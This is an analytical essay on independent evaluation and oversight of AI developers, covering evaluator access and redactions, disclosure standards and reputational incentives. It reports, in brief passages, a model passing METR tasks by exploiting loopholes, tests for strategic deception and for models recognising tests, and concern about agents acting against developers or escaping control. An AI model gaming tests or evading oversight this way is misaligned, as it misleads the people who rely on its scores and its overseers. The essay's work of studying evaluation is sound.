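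Transluce accepts no payment for the pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing. It says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, made the same complaint about the whole programme in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an OpenAI employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo Research, Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI replied that nobody has yet set standards for this kind of evaluation, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

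Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but thought it plainly fell short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling a different commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Mowshowitz thought it plausibly satisfied the accord.

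The ban on publishing results about unreleased models may be the most serious limit on Transluce, because those are the models that Apollo Research worries about most. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings, and Transluce can take disputes to it. This is a real safeguard, because the committee can halt a release, but the public again has to trust a body inside the organisation.

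Delays are easier to defend, at least for some findings. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI wants assessors to give it time to fix problems before they publish. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Transluce already promises developers advance notice of serious flaws where this is likely to reduce harm. If an evaluator found a way past Alder's filter, Alder should get a chance to block it before the evaluator publishes. But if the evaluator found that Alder's summary was misleading, a delay would protect only Alder, because readers would keep relying on the 99% figure.

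Evaluators also restrict themselves. METR (2026) tells its staff not to comment on developers from non-public information, and warns that even confirming that they lack access to something can reveal a secret. Companies would hardly give METR access without such rules. But a METR employee who hears a developer exaggerate usually can't correct the claim in conversation, even if she has seen the real figures, so the correction has to be made in the formal report.

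### Evidence and verdicts

METR's first report from inside Anthropic was a test of these rights. In August 2026 Anthropic had said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document gave a central estimate of just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic also thought it "plausible" that the overall figure was above two. METR calculated from the private numbers that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

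Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with its best estimate, but readers could not tell from it how close that estimate was to two. Outsiders without METR's access could not have known this, and Anthropic did not stop METR from publishing it. This is good evidence that an invited evaluator can expose a weakness in how its host reports research.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) begins by disclosing that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, but readers could not examine that evidence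 and interpret it for themselves.

Companies don't always redact this much. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. But METR was investigating whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. A report on how a company speeds up its research will contain more that a rival could copy.

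Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) had distinguished access from evidence in September, and asked how to make the results of the promised access useful. An evaluator could read every file at Alder, but the official deciding whether to use the filter would be no better informed until the evaluator told her something she could assess. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, likewise said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

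Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, made the fullest case for publishing the evidence in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). She argues that it is too early to talk of "verifying" companies' safety claims, because scientists have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and companies' claims about this risk are too imprecise to prove or disprove. She concludes that evaluators should work like scientists, forming hypotheses, looking for evidence and publishing as much of it as they can.

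She gives three reasons for publishing the evidence. First, companies need to know in detail what their competitors do about safety so they can try it themselves, and in practice they learn this mainly from public documents. Second, scientists outside the companies need the evidence to take part in setting standards. They would share the harm if an AI system escaped control but gain much less than company employees from going faster, so they would probably balance safety and speed differently. Third, publishing the evidence lets other people check the evaluators' work. If evaluators publish only a verdict, a company can hire a lenient evaluator without anyone noticing.

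Cotra admits that evaluators have too little time to publish everything and must accept some redactions. METR's own report on the Hugging Face incident included an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. Readers would still have to trust that evaluators weren't lying. Cotra wants only to spare them from having to trust the evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions.

Her first reason is that competitors should learn from the evidence. About six weeks later, Anthropic explained that it had redacted the evidence to prevent that. They may have different information in mind, since a method for monitoring a model would help a rival with safety, while a method for training one faster would help it compete. But evidence of how much AI speeds up research may be almost the same information as the trade secret. Her other two reasons would still hold if a group of outside scientists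 could read the unredacted report in confidence, though the public would see only the conclusion.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks evaluators to state exactly what claim a test supports and to show that the result is valid. One of its examples is METR's test of GPT-5.4, which estimated how long a task the model could complete, measured by the time a person would need. The first estimate was about 13 hours. METR's reviewers then found that the model had passed some tasks by exploiting loopholes, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours when they stopped counting those as successes. Someone who saw only the final number would not know how much it depended on that decision. The playbook allows exceptions for security and confidentiality, but it gives readers a written standard for judging OpenAI's own system cards.

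### Confidential audits

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, have more faith in confidential review. They point out that many safety and security details are legitimately secret and need expert interpretation, so publishing more isn't enough for people to judge how far to trust a company. In other industries, auditors examine private records and publish conclusions that outsiders rely on.

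A January 2026 paper proposes four "AI Assurance Levels" to distinguish audits by depth. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Level 1 was the best existing practice when the paper came out. Level 2, which the paper recommends as the next goal for the leading developers, requires more access to private information, less reliance on the company's word, and an assessment of the whole company. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4.

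METR's work at Anthropic looks closer to level 2, and Transluce's six weeks with a handful of models look closer to level 1. Neither can rule out that the company is hiding something important.

The paper also proposes rules to keep auditors independent. They should disclose their financial relationships with the company, and people who move between auditing and industry should wait before starting the new job. Standard terms should stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. Auditors should choose their own measures instead of checking the ones the company prefers, and companies should be able to correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions. Brundage and colleagues want urgent work on ways to pay auditors that don't make them depend on the companies they audit, and a public-interest body to oversee auditors.

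OpenAI's programme follows some of this advice, since its protocols cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. But the terms are not standard, and the companies still choose their evaluators. The paper's many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, all of which would get more work if companies adopted the paper's proposals. That interest doesn't make the proposals wrong, and several would restrict the evaluators.

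Cotra and Brundage's team disagree less than they seem to, because an audit needs a precise claim. Accountants can certify a company's profits because they follow agreed rules for calculating them. An auditor could confidentially check Alder's 99% and 60% figures in the same way. Nobody has equivalent rules for deciding whether a model might resist human control, so a confidential verdict on that question is only an expert opinion, and Cotra is right that other experts need to see what it is based on.

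### The dismissed researchers

Employees know more than any outside evaluator, but they may not be a better check, because their employer can fire them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

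The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said that talking to METR was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was how that communication was handled. The three wrote in a letter that they feared OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the investigation's findings and the messages. A company can have good reason to dismiss a sincere critic for mishandling secrets, but it can also use a confidentiality rule as a pretext to get rid of one. The dismissals are therefore weak evidence that OpenAI punishes dissent, but better evidence that dissent is an unreliable check. Whatever the real reason was, colleagues who saw three people lose their jobs after a dispute involving an outside evaluator will probably be more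 careful about what they tell evaluators. California's SB 53 gives them only limited help because its whistleblower protections cover reports to the authorities and to certain people within the company, not to METR.

OpenAI's list of approved employees could help or hinder assessors. Employees on the list have permission to talk to an assessor, so they have less to fear from a vague rule. But OpenAI writes the list, and the employee an assessor most needs to meet may not be on it.

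### Whether an invitation is enough

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has granted. This last objection is the most serious, and it undermines Amodei's comparison with banking, because a bank can't revoke its supervisor's authority.

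The charge that METR is too close to Anthropic looks weaker since the November report, which criticised the company's public wording and announced the redactions in its opening lines. An unwelcome finding from an invited evaluator is quite credible because the company had a chance to prevent it, but a reassuring finding is much weaker evidence. Suppose an official thinks there is a 50% chance that Alder's filter has a serious flaw. If an evaluator with full access would find such a flaw 80% of the time and never raises a false alarm, a clean report lowers that chance to about 17%. If Alder has narrowed the scope so that the evaluator would find the flaw only 40% of the time, a clean report lowers it only to about 38%.

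An evaluator can be independent even if the developer invites it and pays for the work. Listed companies choose and pay their auditors, but they don't decide what an audit must cover. An evaluator loses its independence when the developer can narrow the question, remove evidence or end access because it dislikes the findings. Anthropic and OpenAI still have some of these powers, although their evaluators' right to disclose refusals and redactions makes the powers riskier to abuse.

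A mission to benefit humanity is too vague to require any particular kind of evaluation, so neither company violated its mission by keeping those powers. The September pledges are much more specific. Anthropic has provided the access it promised, and METR published its main conclusions, but a promise to let evaluators publish "key findings" is less useful if readers can't see most of the best evidence for them. OpenAI has not yet provided employee-like access. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027, so OpenAI may still fulfill Altman's pledge, though late.

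A developer that claims to be humanity's trustee should meet a higher standard. A trustee who picked the accountant, chose which ledgers to show and redacted pages before the beneficiaries saw them would not have accounted for the money, even if every redaction had an honest reason. Such a developer can protect real secrets, but someone independent of it should decide which secrets are real. Birch's evaluators would need the same independent review of what they withhold before anyone could rely on a report that found no problems with its filter.

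## How people judge organisations that claim a moral purpose, and how they respond

A developer that claims to serve humanity may face harsher judgement than its rivals when its research misleads people. If it expects this, it could do better research, but it could also hide more of its work or stop making promises. The experiments on how people judge moral claims used charities, shops and invented characters, so their results may not fully apply to AI companies.

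### A bigger fall from a greater height

In *The Moral Disillusionment Model of Organizational Transgressions* (2020), Hornsey, Chapman and colleagues ran three experiments with 1,372 people. Participants read about an online clothes shop called GlobalDress, which they believed was real. It was described to some as an ordinary business and to others as a non-profit with a good cause. They rated how much they trusted it, learned that it had done something wrong, and rated it again. In one experiment the chief executive had committed fraud, in another directors had paid for sex in poor countries, and in the last a supplier had employed children and abused its workers.

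Trust in the non-profit fell further each time. In the supplier experiment, it fell from 6.01 to 2.64 on a seven-point scale, while trust in the business fell from 5.06 to 2.36. The difference between the two drops was a small to medium effect, accounting for 4% to 8% of the variation in trust left unexplained by the rest of the design.

But the non-profit never ended up less trusted than the business. It was still slightly ahead after the supplier scandal, and the two were level after the fraud. Hornsey and colleagues warn managers that a scandal sometimes reverses a non-profit's advantage, though none of their experiments found this for trust. The non-profit seemed to lose more of its advantage when the wrongdoing contradicted its mission. After the news about paying for sex, a non-profit that raised money for women lost its whole lead over the business, while one that raised money for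 the environment kept some of it. The difference between the two charities was only just statistically significant.

Participants' higher initial trust in Alder can explain these results without a double standard. Someone who trusts Alder more than Birch because of Alder's charter has more trust to lose when both publish the same misleading summary. Participants mostly withdrew that extra trust.

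The evidence that people would act differently is weaker. Participants' willingness to buy fell further for the non-profit in only one of the three experiments, the one on fraud, although their willingness to recommend it fell further in the other two. *Expectancy violations after moral transgressions* found that wrongdoing by non-profits did not provoke significantly more vindictive online comments.

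### Profit beside a good cause

OpenAI and Anthropic sell products while claiming to serve everyone, so people may judge them less like charities than like a businessman who donates for publicity. *Tainted Altruism* (Newman and Cain, 2014) found that people can think worse of someone who does good for personal gain than of someone who does no good at all. In an experiment with 162 people, some read about a man who volunteered at a homeless shelter because he wanted to date a woman who worked there. Others read about a man who volunteered at a coffee shop for the same reason. The shelter volunteer scored 4.75 out of 9 for morality and the coffee shop volunteer scored 5.62.

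In another experiment, 93 people imagined hiring a promoter to raise money. Those raising it for a charity would give up about $173,000 on average to avoid a promoter who took a percentage, compared with $59,000 for those raising it for a corporation.

*The tainted altruism effect* (Alcala, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) repeated two of the experiments with 501 people, using a plan recorded in advance. A shop owner who gave millions to a children's hospital for the publicity scored 5.28 out of 9, compared with 6.76 for one who spent the money on advertising. The difference is large, at 0.84 standard deviations.

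The effect is also easy to remove, and Newman called it "pretty malleable" in the Association for Psychological Science's *When Charitable Acts Are ‘Tainted’ by Personal Gain*. People who saw both volunteers in Newman and Cain's study rated them about equally moral. The donor's score rose to 6.56 when Alcala and colleagues pointed out that he could have bought advertising instead, and the advertiser's fell to 5.58 when they pointed out that he could have given to charity.

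The effect was also milder for a real company. Newman and Cain asked 206 people about Gap, which had promised half the profits from some of its products to fighting disease. Mentioning that Gap kept the other half lowered its morality score from 7.12 to 5.93, but people who had heard nothing about the campaign gave it 5.86. The reminder removed the moral credit Gap had gained from the campaign without making it seem less moral than it did to people who hadn't heard of the campaign, although people did like the company less.

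In *Social Rewards Protection Theory*, Hafenbrädl (2026) argues that people punish others for claiming credit they haven't earned. He tested this in six experiments with 4,732 people. In one, the volunteer admitted at his interview that he only wanted a date, and people then judged him the same at the shelter as at the coffee shop. In another, a hotel owner cleaned up a polluted beach only because his guests demanded it. People rated him less moral if he advertised the clean-up (6.53 out of 9) than if he kept it quiet (6.98) or modernised his kitchen and pool instead (7.15).

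If Hafenbrädl is right, a developer would attract less resentment by saying it tests its models carefully because customers pay for safety than by saying it does so to serve humanity. The hotel owner gained by not mentioning the beach, which is a less welcome lesson.

### Hypocrisy as a false signal

*Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jordan, Sommers and colleagues, 2017) starts from the idea that people who condemn a wrong imply that they don't commit it themselves. Participants found such condemnation a more convincing sign of good character than a direct claim to behave well. In one experiment, 451 people judged characters who had secretly done something mildly wrong, such as downloading music illegally. Some characters had called the act immoral, some had falsely denied doing it, and some had said nothing. On average, participants rated the hypocrites 32 out of 100, the liars 36 and the silent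 wrongdoers 45. In a replication with 338 people, hypocrites again scored lower than silent wrongdoers, this time by 12 points, but the sample was too small to tell whether people like hypocrites less than liars.

When characters condemned the wrong but admitted that they sometimes did it themselves, people judged them no worse than the silent wrongdoers. Jordan called the extent of this forgiveness "striking" in Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us*. Admitting to an unrelated wrong didn't help. By analogy, to protect itself Alder would have to say that its filter stops only 60% of disguised requests, not just that all safety research has limits.

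These results apply best to developers that criticise their rivals' carelessness, because promising to benefit humanity doesn't involve condemning anyone. A developer that criticises its rivals may gain more credit than one that only states a mission, but it also has more to lose if it is careless itself.

### Share prices and car recalls

Outside laboratory experiments, a good reputation has sometimes protected companies and sometimes hurt them. Godfrey, Merrill and Hansen (2009) examined 178 legal and regulatory actions against companies between 1993 and 2003. They compared each company's share price after the news with the price expected from the wider market's movements. Companies lost less value if they had done good works for society at large, but not if they had only treated their trading partners well.

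By contrast, Rhee and Haunschild (2006) found that manufacturers in the American car industry with a good reputation suffered more in the market after a recall than those with a poor one.

The two results are compatible if the effect of a good reputation depends on what the reputation is for. A recall contradicts a reputation for well-made cars, but a lawsuit may be unrelated to a company's charitable giving. Janney and Gove (2011) found both patterns in one scandal, in which American companies had backdated executives' share options. Investors reacted less harshly to companies with a good general record on social responsibility, but more harshly to those known for good corporate governance. By the same logic, a developer known for safety might get some leniency over a billing dispute but would suffer more than its rivals over a misleading safety report.

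Investors try to predict profits, though, so a share price can fall because they expect customers to leave, whether or not they think the company deserves it.

### Why these reactions don't settle the standard

How people judge developers doesn't settle how they should judge them. In the shop owner's case, a two-sentence reminder reversed people's verdict even though he had done the same thing for the same reason. A standard for safety research shouldn't depend on whether a critic includes such a reminder. When people saw the volunteers side by side, they no longer thought the one at the shelter was worse, which suggests they wouldn't defend their first reaction.

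People's dislike of hypocrites is easier to defend, because it largely disappears when nobody has been deceived. It supports blaming a developer more harshly if it uses its mission to vouch for findings it knows are weak, but not if it makes an honest mistake.

There is also a practical argument for penalising false claims of virtue. Without penalties, every company would make such claims, and readers could learn nothing about a company from its mission statement. But penalties that are too heavy could also deter honest companies from claiming virtue.

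### When a developer would rather say nothing

Suppose Alder gains g from declaring a mission, perhaps because the mission attracts staff and customers. With probability q, outsiders will catch it in a lapse, such as a misleading safety report. The lapse costs Alder h if it has declared a mission and h₀ if it hasn't. It should declare only if

g > q(h − h₀).

Suppose g is 10, q is 0.2 and h₀ is 20. If h is 60, the expected extra penalty is 0.2 × 40 = 8, which is less than g, so Alder declares its mission. If h is 80, the expected extra penalty is 0.2 × 60 = 12, which is more than g, so Alder stays silent. The tipping point is h = 70. If critics push the penalty above that, Alder no longer makes the promise they were trying to enforce, and its research is no better.

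Silence from some developers is useful. With the same g and h₀, a careful developer with a q of 0.1 would claim a mission if h were below 120, but a careless one with a q of 0.4 would do so only if h were below 45. If h were 60 or 80, only the careful developer would claim a mission, so the claim would help readers tell the two apart.

Alder can also lower q by improving its research. Suppose it could halve q to 0.1 by paying 3 for outside reviewers. Its expected results would then be:

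| Penalty h | Declare, same research | Declare, better research | Stay silent, same research | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 5 | −4 | Declare without improving |
| 60 | −2 | 1 | −4 | Declare and improve |
| 80 | −6 | −1 | −4 | Declare and improve |
| 120 | −14 | −5 | −4 | Stay silent |

Staying silent and improving would give −5 in every row, so a silent Alder has no reason to pay for reviewers. With no extra penalty (h = 20), Alder keeps the benefits of its mission and doesn't improve its research. If h is between 30 and 110, Alder keeps the mission and hires the reviewers, as supporters of harsher blame hope. Above 110, it drops the mission and doesn't improve. The range also depends on what the reviewers cost. If they cost 7 or more, no penalty would persuade Alder to hire them.

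A rule that binds everyone works better. Suppose a regulator set the loss from the lapse at 60 for every developer, with or without a mission. If Alder stayed silent about its mission, it would expect −12 with the same research and −9 with better research, so it would improve its research. So would Birch, which had no mission for critics to hold against it. Alder would also have less reason to stay silent. Even with h at 120, its best choice would be to declare its mission and improve its research, for an expected −5.

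The model's main weakness is that q combines the chance of a lapse with the chance that somebody notices. If Alder misleads readers with probability 0.25 and outsiders catch 80% of such cases, q is 0.2. Alder could halve q by misleading readers half as often or by halving the share of cases that outsiders catch, and the second may be easier. Heavy penalties therefore risk encouraging concealment unless outsiders have enough access to find what a developer would like to hide.

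It's also unclear whether the extra penalty is usually large enough to deter organisations from claiming a moral purpose. In the GlobalDress supplier experiment, being a non-profit added 0.95 points of trust before the scandal and took away an extra 0.67 points after it. If trust were all that mattered, claiming the mission would have been worthwhile even if exposure was certain. A campaign or a lawsuit could harm a developer far more than this kind of loss of trust.

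### Hidden climate targets and cautious executives

Some companies do keep quiet about good intentions. In 2022 South Pole, a consultancy that sells climate services, surveyed more than 1,200 companies and reported that nearly a quarter did not plan to publicise their climate targets beyond what was required. A survey of plans can't establish motives. The usual explanation, which would fit the model, is that the companies feared accusations of greenwashing, or exaggerating how green they are. Some American companies also had reason to fear politicians who opposed climate targets altogether, and would face trouble for having a target even if they met it. Whatever the motive, outsiders can't check a company's progress if they don't know its target.

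A commenter on the forum LessWrong predicted a similar effect from SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The commenter thought the ban would discourage executives from discussing the subject in interviews and blog posts, since they can't say anything false about it if they never mention it. A writer who had summarised the law replied that this would be a problem if the act contained only the ban, but that it also requires companies to publish information about these risks.

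The reply holds for the documents that the act requires, because developers can't choose to stay silent in them. The objection still holds for podcasts, but the effect is probably small. The act excuses honest and reasonable statements, and its maximum penalty per violation is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. OpenAI's and Anthropic's leaders have kept talking about risk since the law took effect, though nobody can count the warnings they decided not to give.

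### Anthropic's revised framework

A developer can keep its declared mission while withdrawing the specific promises that outsiders could check, which is how critics saw Anthropic's revision of its safety framework in February 2026. Since 2023 Anthropic had promised not to train more powerful models unless it had adequate safeguards. According to Time, under the new version Anthropic promises to match or surpass competitors' safety efforts, and to delay development only if its leaders believe both that the company is ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant.

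Kaplan had defended the change by pointing to competitors. In the model's terms, competitors had made the old promise harder to keep, which raised q, so it made sense to withdraw the promise before breaking it.

Khlaaf rejected this, calling the revision "a strategic announcement to show that they're open for business" in remarks that the AI Now Institute republished. She also thought Anthropic's framework had been too narrow from the start, because it focused on future catastrophes and neglected present harms such as ordinary chatbot errors. Criminals have already used Claude in fraud schemes and to steal Mexican government data. Chris Painter of METR told Time he was worried that, without firm thresholds, the danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

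A self-interested retreat and a sincere change of mind would look much the same from outside. But under the new framework Anthropic publishes regular risk reports, like the one METR reviewed, and these counts against the most cynical reading because they give critics more to find. The framework now restricts what Anthropic builds less than it did before, but it requires the company to show more of its reasoning, which is better for scientific conduct.

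Anthropic announced the change openly, which, going by Jordan's findings, should have softened the criticism. But the honest hypocrites in those experiments admitted their behaviour before anyone had relied on what they said. Anthropic's employees and customers had been able to rely on the old promise for more than two years.

### Untrustworthy compared with whom?

In November 2025, three months before the revision, the AI safety campaigner Mikhail Samin published an essay arguing that Anthropic was untrustworthy. He accused its leaders of quietly weakening earlier versions of the framework, lobbying against strong regulation, and letting early supporters believe that the company would not push the frontier of AI capabilities. According to Samin, this was understood as a commitment by Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, and by Nishad Singh, a former executive of the cryptocurrency exchange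 FTX, which had also invested. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which by the company's own account did push the frontier. Some employees later said that holding back had once been a general aim but never an explicit policy.

Samin quoted a forum post that listed six possible explanations, ranging from investors reading too much into Amodei's words to Amodei lying to them. The post's author thought even careless wording was a serious fault in someone raising huge sums to build a dangerous technology.

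Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that Samin had collected evidence of "various shady things". But he called "Anthropic is untrustworthy" an "extremely low-resolution claim", and asked whether Samin was comparing Anthropic with other AI laboratories, companies in general or people in general. Ngo wanted fewer accusations with better evidence, each tied to a clear standard that Anthropic had broken. For instance, Samin had written that Anthropic was now basically just as focused on selling products. Ngo said that supporting a comparison with OpenAI would require knowing how each company divided its staff, computing power and executives' time.

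Samin replied that a simple description of a complicated organisation can still be true, and he asked to be shown specific errors. Another reader thought the question was whether to expect Anthropic to keep a commitment when it has an incentive to break it, and that everyone's motives were irrelevant.

That is the most useful of these tests because anyone could apply it to every developer. They would list each company's dated, checkable commitments and record which ones it kept. They would also have to record how much each company had promised, or a developer that never committed to anything would have a perfect score. Samin's essay covers only Anthropic in depth, so it can't show that Anthropic's safety reports deserve less trust than Google DeepMind's or xAI's. But any of Samin's charges that hold up would matter to someone deciding whether to accept an Anthropic result without checking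 it, even if every competitor were worse.

Participants also discussed whether critics were being naive. One accepted that keeping every promise would disadvantage a company in the current race, but pointed out that financial auditors and firms in many safety-critical industries depend on a reputation for honesty and can quickly go bankrupt without it. AI could become like that too if customers came to see using a less trustworthy company as irresponsible. An OpenAI employee denied that OpenAI and Anthropic were untrustworthy. The employee said it made sense for leaders to update their views in a field where people are still learning, but accepted that OpenAI was "not entitled to our users' trust" and had to keep earning it.

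The history of auditing only partly supports the optimists' view. Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, collapsed within months in 2002 over its work for the energy company Enron. But listed companies buy audits because the law requires them to. The accounting scandals of that period also led Congress to create a public board that inspects every firm that audits listed companies, whatever the firm says about its purpose. An AI developer has much less reason to make the effort to be that trustworthy while its customers can't tell it apart from a careless competitor.

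## What a stricter standard would require

Customers could more easily tell careful developers from careless ones if every developer had to present its evidence in the same way. Researchers have drafted detailed rules for this, some for conference papers, some for AI safety research in general, and some for the system cards that developers publish with their models.

### Weaker evidence, weaker claims

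Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) argue in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* that in most of machine learning, researchers have to disclose more when they make a more consequential claim, but that the reverse is true in AI safety. They call this an "evidential inversion". A team that reports a score on a standard image-recognition test usually releases its code, model and test set, while a developer that calls its model a low risk to society often publishes no method that a reader could follow.

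This ranking is the team's own judgement, based partly on transparency indexes. It also rates ordinary research too highly, since even ICML's top papers are often hard to reproduce. But the team is right that outsiders can hardly check many of the most important safety claims.

The proposed rule would cover any NeurIPS paper claiming that a powerful general-purpose model is safe enough, adequately safeguarded or below a danger threshold. It would also cover any paper reporting a test of whether a model can help with weapons of mass destruction, hack autonomously, replicate itself or deceive strategically, regardless of the result or the model's size. Authors therefore couldn't avoid the rule by reporting such a test and leaving readers to draw the conclusion.

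Authors would have to list every safety claim in the paper. For each claim, they would state what evidence a reader needs to evaluate it, which version of the model they tested, whether they tested it offline or in live use, and which filters and monitors were running. They would also describe the main uncertainties, such as grading errors or the chance that the model recognised the test, and place the claim in one of three tiers.

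| Tier | When it applies | What the authors disclose | What they may conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public (the default) | Publication would not materially increase the danger | Prompts, code, grading rules and model version, so that others can rerun the test | Whatever the evidence supports |
| Controlled | Publication would be dangerous, but confidential review is possible | The full evidence to a confidential panel, and a summary and the reasons for secrecy to the public | A strong but qualified claim |
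| Restricted | Even confidential review is not possible | The claim, and why nobody outside can check it | Background only, with no conclusion about danger thresholds or release |

Vishwarupe and colleagues call the principle behind the last column "right-scaling the claim". A developer may keep its evidence secret, but then it can't use that evidence to assure readers that a model is safe.

The restricted tier would weaken warnings as much as reassurances. This is a mistake because a warning can justify action on less evidence than a reassurance can. If a developer finds that its model has crossed a danger threshold, it should report this and how sure it is, even if it can't show anyone the test.

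To show how the controlled tier would work, Vishwarupe and colleagues invent a paper claiming that a model stays below a biological danger threshold on 2,400 secret prompts. The hypothetical panel accepts the claim with three caveats. The AI grader disagreed with the majority of human graders on about 8% of a sample, the testers hadn't given the model the software it would need to work as an agent, and nobody had checked whether it recognised the test. The public summary calls these gaps "minor", but the missing software may not be, since a model tested without the right tools can look much weaker than it is. A panel with full access can still be too lenient, which is a good reason to publish its caveats.

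### Navaie's code and its scores

Navaie proposes a code of eight principles for AI safety research, wherever it appears:

1. Register hypotheses in advance and release code, data and models, with documented exceptions for dangerous material.
2. Report failures as well as successes, and disclose funding, conflicts of interest and privileged access.
3. Claim no more than the measured evidence supports.
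4. Have outsiders make at least one hostile attempt to replicate any major safety claim.
5. Keep data and models in permanent, labelled versions.
6. Publish attempts to break the result.
7. Keep an up-to-date register of what remains uncertain.
8. Separate speculation from fact.

A scorer gives a paper 0 on a principle if the practice is absent, 1 if it is partial and 2 if the paper meets a written threshold. Scorers may use only the paper and what it links to, and choose the lower score when in doubt. The scoring guide defines the eighth principle differently from the list, as whether the paper explains which decisions its result can support. The code's requirements increase with the stakes. An exploratory paper must label its conjectures, note uncertainties and disclose conflicts of interest, while a claim used to justify releasing a model must normally meet all eight principles.

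In a pilot study, Navaie checked ten safety papers for five simpler yes-or-no markers. Nine discussed their limitations or remaining risks in some depth. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim (95% confidence interval 0 to 27.8%). Navaie concludes that independent verification "cannot be common", which is a little too strong because the interval includes rates above one in four. The zero also partly reflects the choice of marker, since a new paper can hardly cite a replication that nobody has had time to do. Navaie warns that the sample is small, that one person did all the coding, and that the markers are only proxies for good practice. A study of at least 30 papers, with two coders, is under way.

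In a separate audit, Navaie applied the scoring guide to eight influential papers. A second person independently scored three of them and gave the same score in 20 of 24 cases. The agreement statistic was 0.79, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This is encouraging, but it shows only that two people scored three papers similarly. Navaie did not choose the eight papers at random, and says it is still unknown whether research that scores higher is more reliable.

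The audit's text also doesn't quite match its table. Navaie writes that independent verification and uncertainty accounting scored near zero. In the table, independent verification averages about 0.6 out of 2, while full reporting and uncertainty accounting score zero in every group. If those scores are right, authors most need to start reporting failed experiments and keeping a proper register of uncertainties.

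Developers might learn to satisfy the form of such a code and ignore its purpose. Navaie suggests seven safeguards against this:

- random checks of accepted papers
- a lottery that picks high-stakes claims for independent verification
- digital fingerprints that reveal later changes to released files
- a public page for reporting errors
- a public log of what the authors withheld and why
- minimum contents for reports of attempts to break a model
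- disclosure of any access that other researchers lack

The lottery would probably do the most good. If it picked one claim in ten, a developer that made 20 such claims a year would have an 88% chance of facing at least one check, and couldn't know in advance which claims would be checked. Navaie accepts that a rich company could still produce convincing but empty paperwork.

### A checklist for system cards

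McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) wrote a narrower standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)*, after consulting 23 experts, some of them from AI companies. It covers how system cards report chemical and biological benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Its 28 criteria concern the threat a test relates to, how the testers built and graded the test, how they got the model to do its best, how the model and people scored, and what the developer concluded. Each criterion is worth one point, or half a point for partial compliance. The information has to be in the card itself, so that readers don't have to search for it.

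One of STREAM's sample answers shows how much detail it requires. In it, a developer records in advance that a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that its model lacks expert skill at solving laboratory problems. A higher score would mean the model needed further testing. Readers can then see which result would have changed the developer's conclusion.

STREAM grades reporting, not safety, so a company could get full marks for honestly reporting a bad test. It also leaves out trials with people and open-ended attempts to misuse a model, which is a large gap for some developers. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, benchmarks made up about 80% of the biological tests in Google DeepMind's cards, but only about 50% of OpenAI's and 40% of Anthropic's.

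The only published scores seem to be in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, by three of STREAM's creators. They scored three model cards from spring 2025, before the standard existed, and chose them because they were unusually detailed.

| System card | Criteria met at least partly, on its best-reported test |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
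| Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

All three cards failed to meet the same seven criteria, including those for providing a sample question and for stating which results would have refuted the developer's conclusion. The scorers sent their judgements to the companies and considered any objections. But the scores are more than a year old, and the scorers say that three cards may not be representative.

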